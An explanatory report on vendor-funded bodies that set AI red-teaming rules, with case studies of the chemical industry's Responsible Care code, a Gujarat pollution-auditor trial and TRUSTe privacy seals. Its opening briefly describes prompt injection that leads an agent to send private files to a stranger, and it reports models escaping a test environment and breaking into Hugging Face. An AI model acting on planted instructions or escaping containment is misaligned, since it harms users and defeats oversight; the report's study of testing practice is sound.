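# How vendor-funded consortia shape what counts as adequate AI red teaming

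## AI red teaming and the industry bodies that define it

AI red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or do harm. A tester might coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or hide an instruction in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page sends private files to a stranger. AI companies cite such tests when they release new models, and governments have written the practice into policy, but neither has settled how much testing is enough. Much of the detail comes instead from vendor-funded consortia, which write shared rules and are supported by fees, sponsorship or staff time from firms that sell what the rules cover.

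The term "red team" comes from the US military, which by the 1960s was using it for the people who played the Soviet side in planning exercises. Computer security specialists later adopted it. The term entered US AI policy in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the term stayed in use.

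In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six red-teaming exercises, on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and surveyed 104 research papers to see what the term covered in practice. They found no agreement on what to attack, who should attack it or what would count as success. Crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Two of the other exercises ran for six or seven months. All six found harmful behaviour, yet none led a company to withhold its model, and only three companies or organisers published specific examples. They concluded that red teaming is useful, but that offering it as the answer to every risk comes close to security theater. The case studies rely on what companies chose to disclose, so they may miss careful work done in private.

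### Penetration tests, benchmarks and red teams

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a computer system, such as a bank's web server, and report the holes they used, which usually come from a faulty line of code or a bad setting. Red teamers start from an adversary and work out what that person would want and how they might get it. With AI, the harm may be a sentence the model writes, with no single bug behind it, and the same prompt may work on one try and fail on the next nine. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software-security nonprofit, therefore tells testers to report how often an attack works rather than a single pass or fail. Penetration testing and red teaming overlap, since an AI agent also runs on servers with ordinary security holes.

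A fixed benchmark tests every model with the same prompts and scoring rule. AdvBench, a well-known one, has 520 harmful requests. Anyone can repeat such a test, but a developer can also train a model to pass it. A red teamer changes the attack after each reply and can target the whole product, including its filters and the tools it controls. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own work, describes testing the whole product as the purpose of red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), however, argues that most current efforts still concentrate on technical flaws in the model or chatbot.

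In practice, red teaming and benchmarking overlap. OWASP AI Exchange notes that attack tools typically come with a ready-made set of attacks. A tester who runs that set unchanged has in effect run a benchmark.

### Why no number says "enough"

Red teamers often describe their aim as coverage, which *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) explains as a full view of a system's "harm surface". Nobody knows the full extent of that surface, so nobody can say what share of it a team has explored.

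Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge (a person or another model) marks as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method scoring 65% may not be more effective than one scoring 40%. The two rates are comparable only if both teams defined success in the same way, used the same kinds of harmful request and counted attempts in the same way. Against the same model, a team that tries each request many times and keeps the best result will report a higher rate than a team that tries once.

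The results of red teaming also depend on the instructions given to testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that their instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. They ranged from one line to more than five hundred words, and from detailed definitions of harm to none at all. The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's and Meta's, and had a model rewrite them into 45 versions. They gave each version to the same attacking model and aimed the resulting 22,500 attacks at five target models. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

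A report that finds few problems may therefore reflect the brief nearly as much as the system. The attacker in this experiment was a program, and human testers may respond to wording differently, though the main patterns held when the attacker was a frontier model. The review also had to rely on public reports, and industry red teaming often happens in confidential settings. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) gives this confidentiality as the reason its researchers interviewed 22 practitioners instead of watching them work.

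There is also a statistical limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a spotless result is worth. If a model does harm on one prompt in a hundred, the chance that it gets through 299 independent prompts without a slip is 0.99^299, just under 5%, so 299 clean prompts are decent evidence against a harm rate that high. Rare harms are another matter. To compare a worrying harm rate p with an acceptable rate q, one computes how much likelier a clean sheet of n prompts is under the first than under the second:

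[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]^n

A run of 520 prompts with no failures is 0.77 times as likely if the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 as it is if the rate is half that. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 44%. Even 100,000 prompts with no failures could not halve the odds of the higher rate, relative to a rate half as large, if the higher rate were below roughly 1.4 in 100,000.

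The number of tests needed thus depends on the harm rate, which the tester does not know. A skilled attacker can do much better than a fixed list, but only if the attack succeeds far more often against dangerous systems than against safe ones. If it succeeds nine times in ten against both, a failed attack does not help the tester tell which kind of system they faced. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security vendor, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

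Somebody still has to choose the harms, the attacks and the stopping point. Where measurement gives no answer, a published rule can supply one.

### Terms

- *Standard*: a published set of shared requirements or methods. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII developed one named TRACE, for evidence about how AI agents run, and gave it to the Linux Foundation, as Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, reported.
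- *Certification mark*: a seal or certificate saying that a product, firm or person met a stated standard, such as a "tested for prompt injection" badge on a chatbot maker's website.
- *Accreditation*: approval of the firm that does the testing or certifying, as distinct from the thing it tests. A body that vets a laboratory before the laboratory may award the badge is accrediting it.
- *Capture*: rules bent towards the interest of those who fund or write them, compared with what the rules' users need. A committee of chatbot makers might drop a test that buyers want because most of the makers' products fail it.
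- *Checklist drift*: the gradual replacement of a test's purpose by the items that are easy to list and tick. A tester runs ten listed attacks and stops, although the real danger is the agent's access to the payroll.
- *Assurance quality*: how well a pass predicts that the system is in fact safe or secure. If certified products suffer as many breaches as comparable uncertified ones, the certificate has little of it.

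Red teaming can turn into a checklist exercise without anyone acting in bad faith. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study of 17 practitioners in China, uses organisational theory to explain why. When results are hard to judge, organisations put their effort into procedure, and red teaming can become a formality.

*Scope* is what a test or certificate covers and leaves out. A *third-party evaluator* is a tester outside the company that makes the system, regardless of who pays for the test. A *self-regulatory organization* is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its own members.

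### How the money gets in, and how the rules get out

Vendors pay for rule-writing in several ways, including annual membership dues, which may come with a vote or a committee seat, and sponsorship, which is often tiered. MeriTalk's *Tech Biggies Launch Secure by Design AI Coalition* lists six founding "premier sponsors" of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which Google announced in July 2024: Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others joined below that tier. Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024) reported that the coalition's early plans included resources for measuring the risk of AI tools, so some of its sponsors were paying for risk measures that could apply to their own products.

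Certification fees come from firms that want the mark, so a strict certifier may drive away its own customers. Staff lent by vendors are the hardest contribution to trace in a budget, because an engineer on a vendor's payroll can spend a few months drafting a rule and that work may not appear in the consortium's accounts.

Once a list of risk categories exists, other organizations adopt it, mostly because copying a list takes less work than writing one. AISF, which is still in its founding phase, plans to create security controls mapped to OWASP's Top 10 risks for language models and to three other frameworks, and then to issue certificates. Credo AI has built AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, into the software it sells for managing AI risk. The frameworks then spread to purchasing, where a buyer who cannot judge a red-team report can still ask whether the supplier follows a named framework,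 and that question then goes into the contract.

The 2023 executive order required NIST to produce red-teaming guidance, and NIST set up a consortium of more than 200 organisations, including AI developers, to help. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes the arrangement. In this way, a category that a company drew up for its own use can enter official guidance without any legislator reviewing it.

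### Two bodies founded in 2026

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA promised open tools for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* puts the number of founders at more than 35, while SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) puts it at roughly two dozen. A week after the launch, the alliance had more than 120 members. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the leading frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general AI models), had not joined.

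The alliance published its first proposed rules, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August. Members would report security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses through a confidential channel. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn those affected, look for recurring failures and publish recommendations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that members would have deadlines, such as 72 hours to notify customers. SAFE deals with incidents rather than red teaming itself, but a record of real failures is about the best source for deciding what to test.

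Staff of NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, which Red Hat presents, for its part, as ordinary community work. Most of these firms sell AI or security products. Hugging Face had also just been the victim of the summer's best-known incident, and few outsiders could have known as much about it. Members also contributed code, including PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) put the draft out for public comment. Virtualization Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reported that the alliance itself had moved under the foundation's governance by early September. A neutral host makes it harder for one company to steer the alliance, but does not by itself change which companies have engineers to spare for drafting.

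The AI Trust and Security Consortium launched on 11 August 2026. Enterprise DNA (2026), a consultancy, describes it as a group of at most 50 security and technology executives who will share incidents and vendor performance data in confidence. They plan to write reference designs, lists of controls that security teams can audit, and governance models for company boards. The founding premise is that practitioners should do this work, "not vendors with products to sell".

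Trust3 AI, a vendor of AI governance software, issued the launch release, *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026). Two of the three founders that Enterprise DNA names had ties to the company. Ulf Mattsson had joined its advisory board, according to *Protegrity Founder Ulf Mattsson Joins Trust3 AI's Advisory Board*, and Maggie Amato mentioned "my focus at Trust3 AI" in a statement that CIO Influence published. These ties are a reason to check whether the consortium is "practitioner-led," though they don't prove that Trust3 AI pays for it or controls its votes.

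These two joined a crowded field. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says its students get different answers from different authorities when they ask which AI security framework to follow. It has joined NIST, OWASP, CoSAI and others in a forum named MOSAIC to address this. The Appia Foundation, one of the newer arrivals, has fierce competitors among its founders, according to BriefGlance's *Appia Foundation Launches to Forge a Standard for Verifiable AI Trust*. Poireault (2026) reported in *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms* that more than 70 security organisations signed an AI charter issued by CREST, a membership body for security-testing firms.

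| Body | AI rules or guidance | Who funds or staffs it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Security guidance and tools for developers | Sponsors in tiers, with Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal at the top | MeriTalk |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | SAFE incident-reporting draft; open tools | Member companies, through staff time and code | SiliconANGLE |
| AI Trust and Security Consortium | Planned controls and reference designs | No funder named; a vendor, Trust3 AI, issued the launch release | Enterprise DNA |
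| Appia Foundation | Planned standard for checking AI systems against new rules | Founding companies, with the Linux Foundation | BriefGlance |
| CREST | Charter on responsible use of AI in security | Member security firms | Poireault |
| NIST | Risk framework and testing guidelines | US government | Carnegie Mellon University |

OWASP, the Frontier Model Forum (which leading AI developers fund) and the benchmark consortium MLCommons also publish guidance or tests.

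### Knowledge or gain

One explanation for why vendors write so many of these rules is that they know the most. A developer sees the logs, the unreleased versions and the attacks that nearly worked, while an outside tester often gets only the interface that customers use. Vendors' employees have also written some of the sharpest criticism of current practice. Only Microsoft researchers wrote the attack-success-rate paper, and four Google researchers helped write the 2026 study of instructions, which Google also helped fund. These papers suggest that vendor funding does not always lead to flattering conclusions, but they are not binding, as a standard may be.

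The other explanation is that vendors benefit. A firm that drafts a rule can leave out the test its product fails, require a feature it already sells, and present the rule to regulators as a reason to hold off on their own. After reading public comments to NIST, Feffer and colleagues concluded in 2024 that public discussion of red teaming did more to reassure regulators than to offer them a concrete solution. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* cites critics who say that in-house teams favour harm categories developers created over those users might name.

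Vendors may draft red-teaming rules because they have the relevant knowledge or because they stand to gain, and both can be true of the same firm. Since either reason would put vendors among the authors, a rule's omissions are better evidence of motive than its list of authors. If knowledge is the reason, the gaps should fall where testing is hard for everyone, and independent experts with the same access should write much the same rules. If gain is the reason, the gaps should match the sponsors' weak spots, and drafts should become more lenient after sponsors comment. Researchers can also compare the findings of auditors whom the tested firm chooses and pays with those of independent auditors on the same products, and compare how certified and uncertified products fare afterwards. A consortium that publicly fails a product from one of its largest funders gives better evidence of independence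 than any governance charter.

Five questions collect that evidence, and they suit a factory inspection or a web privacy seal as well as a chatbot certificate.

1. *Who pays?* This covers the rule-writing body's income and also the individual test, since the firm under test may choose and pay its own tester.
2. *Who votes?* Some bodies sell seats and others elect them, and an open comment period is not a vote.
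3. *What does the test measure?* The answer includes the scope, and how close the measured thing lies to the harm that people care about.
4. *Who checks the result?* A tester's report may go to someone with the skill and the access to repeat the work, or to nobody.
5. *What follows a failure?* It may be a fine, a lost certificate or a published notice, or the firm may simply try again with a more obliging tester.

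## Pollution control: an industry code and an experiment with paid auditors

Pollution control offers better evidence on the five questions than most fields, because researchers can compare what a firm promised, or what its auditor reported, with what its plants emitted. In the United States, economists tracked the plants of firms that had signed up to the chemical industry's own code of conduct. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator let economists change how auditors were chosen and paid, to see whether they would report more honestly.

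### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little on its own to protect its reputation. In October 1989 the industry's US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe.

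Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them, on matters such as emergency planning, worker safety and pollution prevention. The codes listed what a firm should have in place but let each firm decide how much cleaner to become. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but King and Lenox point out that saving office paper could have met this requirement. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) reports that the accident rules likewise required managers to assess risks, write an emergency plan and train their staff, but set no level of safety that the plant had to reach.

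Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association's stated policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but at the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason was that antitrust rules limit how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. Another was that the board consisted of chemical executives, who would have had to punish their peers. The board relied on embarrassment instead, for example by showing a lagging firm's record to a closed meeting of chief executives.

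In 1989, people disagreed about whether embarrassment would be enough. Supporters of self-regulation expected peer pressure, new norms and shared know-how to improve the worst firms, while sceptics expected free riding. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the damage from one firm's failure, which gives each firm a reason to leave the effort to others. A dirty firm might even join because membership would give it cover.

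King and Lenox tested the two predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which US factories report their yearly emissions of listed chemicals. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below the level predicted from its size and line of business, and compared the association's members with chemical firms outside it. The association had only 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

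Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 standard deviations a year on the relative score. Once the code began, the yearly rate of reduction in absolute emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress while falling behind non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped non-members improve more than it helped members, perhaps by directing outside pressure at non-members.

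They were cautious about blaming the code. When they compared each firm with its own past, the gap in relative scores was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more scrupulously at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The safer conclusion is that the code did not speed up its members' improvement.

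### Firms that choose to join

A firm that expects to struggle to cut its emissions might join for the reputation, which would make the code appear to have slowed its progress. To avoid this problem, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a draft of a study they published in 2013, looked at companies with several plants. Suppose local pressure makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, so a Dow plant in Louisiana may end up in the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They used such differences between sister plants, along with firms' membership of the association before the code existed, to isolate the effect of joining. They compared members' plants with similar plants whose owners had not joined. The method would mislead if cleaning up one plant made it cheaper to clean up its sisters,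 though their statistical checks gave no sign of a problem.

They also thought King and Lenox's output data were unreliable. Plants are supposed to give the register the ratio of this year's production to last year's, but a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 8 or 80 instead of 0.8.

The published version covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average relative to comparable plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. The draft covered 2,735 plants. Its main estimate, for air pollution per employee, was not distinguishable from zero, and only some versions of the analysis showed an increase, of 7% to 9%. The estimate changed too much between the draft and the published version to be a good guide to how much harm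 the code did. But even at the favourable end of the draft's 95% range, joining cut pollution by only 2%.

### Outside certification

By 2002 the association had begun to change the programme. Terry Yosie, the vice president responsible for it, told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed outside certification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme.

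Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that the requirement had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after it took effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 facilities and found no significant change in accidents.

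Accidents, however, are the one area where the uncertified code did some good. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership improved safety. One possible reason is that an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, which gives the firm its own motive to use good advice on preventing accidents, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

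The code's requirements help explain why the certifiers had no effect on emissions. If a code requires a plan, a training course and a target that the firm chooses, an honest auditor can confirm that all three exist at a plant that pollutes as much as before. The association now says that third parties audit about 1,200 member facilities. American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members' hazardous air pollutants had risen 2% since 2017, with 14% more facilities reporting them. The association's latest figures, in American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, show a 6% reduction. Neither set of figures compares members with other firms, so neither can show whether the code made a difference.

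Some industry bodies have done better. King and Lenox discuss the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators run. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members, they competed less, and a federal regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

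### Auditors who work for the plant

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board was willing to punish polluters but could not trust the reports it received. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose an audit firm certified by the Board, agreed a price with it and paid for the audit. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent their report to the factory and the Board.

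As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to be recertified every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could also lose its certificate for filing false reports. Even with these rules, an auditor known for strictness could expect to lose customers.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, for an audit, while a full audit of a textile plant, with all its samples and laboratory work, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator's staff considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished,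 arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

### The trial

The trial included all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in five ways.

1. *Random assignment.* The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result. It could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
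2. *A central pool.* The auditor's fee came from money that the researchers had raised for the study, so the plant had no payment to withhold.
3. *A fixed fee.* Auditors received 45,000 rupees whatever they reported, enough to cover the sampling and leave a modest profit.
4. *Repeat measurements.* Staff of engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to remeasure a random 20% of the readings. They tested for the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" would happen, but not where.
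5. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges take readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

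Under the old system, the auditors' reports differed greatly from the backchecks. For suspended particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and put 73% of all plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backchecks put 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. They also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Apparently it was cheaper to write down a routine narrow pass than to measure and document a very low reading.

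Part of the gap might have arisen even if auditors reported honestly, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the backchecks came as a surprise. But most of the gap disappeared under the new system, where plants also knew the date of the audit.

### What false passes do to the regulator's picture

If the regulator received 1,000 readings from each group, covering all eight pollutants in the analysis, the rates that Duflo and colleagues found would give the following results.

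| Per 1,000 readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, by backcheck | 443 | 385 |
| Over the limit, by auditor's report | 155 | 331 |
| Passes reported | 845 | 669 |
| False passes | 288 | 54 |

Under the old system the regulator hears of about one violation in three, and about a third of the passes on file are false. Under the new one, 8% of the passes are false. The number of false passes falls by 81%. (The example assumes that no auditor reports a clean reading as a dirty one, because the published rates give only the net difference.)

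The table also shows that the number of violations auditors reported more than doubled, from 155 to 331, while the true number if anything fell. An official who judged the reform only by the auditors' reports would wrongly conclude that violations had risen.

Nine audit firms in the first year, and 15 in the second, worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The difference therefore wasn't simply a result of better auditors moving to the new system.

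About six months after the last audit, a separate survey also found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely changed because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk of severe action if auditors reported honestly. The regulator's most severe measures were closure warnings and orders to cut off electricity. These made up more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

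The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. They roughly estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

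### Which change did the work

The trial is the best causal evidence on what happens when the audited firm stops choosing and paying its auditor, but it tested several changes together. The researchers had too few plants to test random assignment, the central payment pool, the fixed fee and the backchecks separately, so the results cannot show how much each contributed or whether pooled payment would work by itself.

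Duflo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that any one part of the reform would work without the others. If plants could still choose their auditor, auditors known to be lenient would attract work no matter who paid them. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors without enough money to take the samples. A higher fee without backchecks would pay auditors more without giving them a reason to report differently. Duflo and colleagues base these arguments on economic theory and earlier studies of corruption.

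The effect of paying for accuracy is easier to isolate because the bonuses began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the bonuses started. The experiment did not randomize who got the bonuses or when, so something else may have changed that year, but the timing is consistent with the bonuses having an effect. The evidence that backchecks improved accuracy is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a surprise backcheck at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at such plants afterwards, perhaps because they had learned that their work might be checked.

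### Beyond pollution

The conflict of interest also exists outside Gujarat. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. They cite Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

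The remedy may work less well in other settings. Financial auditors need a long time to learn a client's books, so randomly assigning a new auditor every year would waste much of that effort, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. Honest reports also changed plants' behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. The trial also lasted only two years, which may not have been long enough for auditors and backcheckers to start colluding.

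The hardest condition to reproduce is the cheap second measurement. Two teams with the same equipment can sample the same outlet ten days apart and expect roughly the same answer, so a large gap that consistently runs in one direction suggests that the auditor misreported. If a repeat test costs as much as the first, or if two honest testers would often disagree, there is no agreed figure on which to base an auditor's pay. Random assignment and pooled payment, which some people now propose for AI evaluators, would still remove a tester's reason to please the client. But without something like the backchecks, it would be hard to tell whether the reports had become more truthful.

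## TRUSTe and the web privacy seal

Websites that bought a privacy seal in the late 1990s chose and paid their own certifier, which the Gujarat trial later stopped factories from doing. The best-known certifier was TRUSTe. Its logo on a registration or checkout page signaled to visitors that an outsider had looked at how the site handled personal information. No second team rechecked TRUSTe's decisions. As a substitute, in 2006 Benjamin Edelman, then an economics student at Harvard, compared TRUSTe's member list with the results of another company's automated safety tests.

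### Founders, sponsors and fees

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and CommerceNet, an e-commerce consortium, founded TRUSTe as a non-profit in June 1997. Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy?* (2011) credits the founding to Lori Fena and Charles Jennings, who wanted websites to disclose what they did with visitors' data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, was threatening to regulate online privacy, and the companies behind TRUSTe supported it partly because they preferred private certification, according to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009). In July 1999 the FTC endorsed privacy seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation, citing TRUSTe and a competitor, the Better Business Bureau's BBBOnline.

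TRUSTe was funded by sponsorship and licence fees. Internet News' *Microsoft Becomes TRUSTe Sponsor and Licensee* listed America Online, AT&T, Excite, IBM and Microsoft among the early sponsors, and put the yearly fee for the seal at $249 to $4,999, depending on the applicant's revenue. Microsoft thus helped fund the certifier whose seal it displayed. TRUSTe's fact sheet gave its seal revenue as $3.1 million at the end of 2004, and Microsoft and America Online were still sponsors in 2006.

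### What the seal certified

An applicant downloaded a licence agreement, paid the fee and worked with TRUSTe on a statement of how the site would use personal information. It could then display the seal, which meant that the site kept to its own stated policy. At first TRUSTe required only that a site have a policy and set no minimum for its contents, so a shop could sell its customers' addresses and still meet the standard if its policy said it would sell them.

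TRUSTe later added requirements, but Edelman points out that some duplicated existing rules. Federal law already required senders of commercial email to let people unsubscribe, and the card networks already required encryption of card numbers. Maxmoolah, a certified site, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partner offers. Its policy allowed it to share their email addresses with other companies, and one test address received 485 emails a week.

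### Complaints that fell outside the seal

In March 1999 Jason Catlett, president of the privacy firm Junkbusters, filed a complaint about Microsoft. As Tech Monitor reported, registering Windows 98 sent Microsoft a number that identified the customer's computer, even if the customer had chosen not to send it. TRUSTe's seal covered Microsoft's website, but Windows had sent the number. TRUSTe replied that the problem might lie outside the licence agreement, and later ruled that Microsoft.com had complied with all of TRUSTe's principles.

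The boundary was debatable even on TRUSTe's terms. Slashdot's commentary *TRUSTe Decides Its Own Fate Today* pointed out that Microsoft's privacy page, which carried the seal, also discussed software registration and claimed that TRUSTe's guidelines covered it. According to Slashdot's *TRUSTe and RealNetworks Wrap-Up*, TRUSTe had asked Microsoft for an audit and Microsoft had refused.

In November 1999 TRUSTe applied the same reasoning to RealNetworks, whose RealJukebox music player had collected users' personal data without their knowledge. "They didn't breach the contract," TRUSTe's spokesman, Dave Steer, told Salon (*Honesty is the best policy*, 1999). He added that a site would have to violate its policy repeatedly to lose the seal, and that TRUSTe had never revoked one. But according to Slashdot, another clause let TRUSTe end a licence for any reason. So although TRUSTe did not have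 to act, the contract does not explain why it chose not to.

Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) attributed TRUSTe's failure to act in several prominent cases involving its biggest sponsors, Microsoft and AOL, to the influence of money. The record is a little more mixed. When a security problem hit Hotmail, Microsoft's web-based email service, in August 1999, TRUSTe and Microsoft together commissioned a report from a large accounting firm. Microsoft (1999) announced that the firm's inquiry had confirmed the problem was resolved. Hotmail ran on the web, so TRUSTe could not use the scope rule to decline the case. The rule's narrow scope may have protected sponsors more effectively than any favour in a particular case.

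TRUSTe responded to the RealNetworks affair by promising to cover software as well, but it did not start its software programme until 2006. In the meantime, companies that made intrusive software could still get the seal for their websites. One was Direct Revenue, whose advertising program often installed itself without consent, reported which sites the user visited and disguised itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

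### Edelman's comparison

Edelman started with about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large US internet provider, and used the certifiers' published membership lists to identify which were certified. To decide which sites were untrustworthy, he used SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites with automated systems. One system entered a unique email address into every web form it found, then counted the messages each address received. Another downloaded each program on offer, installed it on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Others looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

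| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

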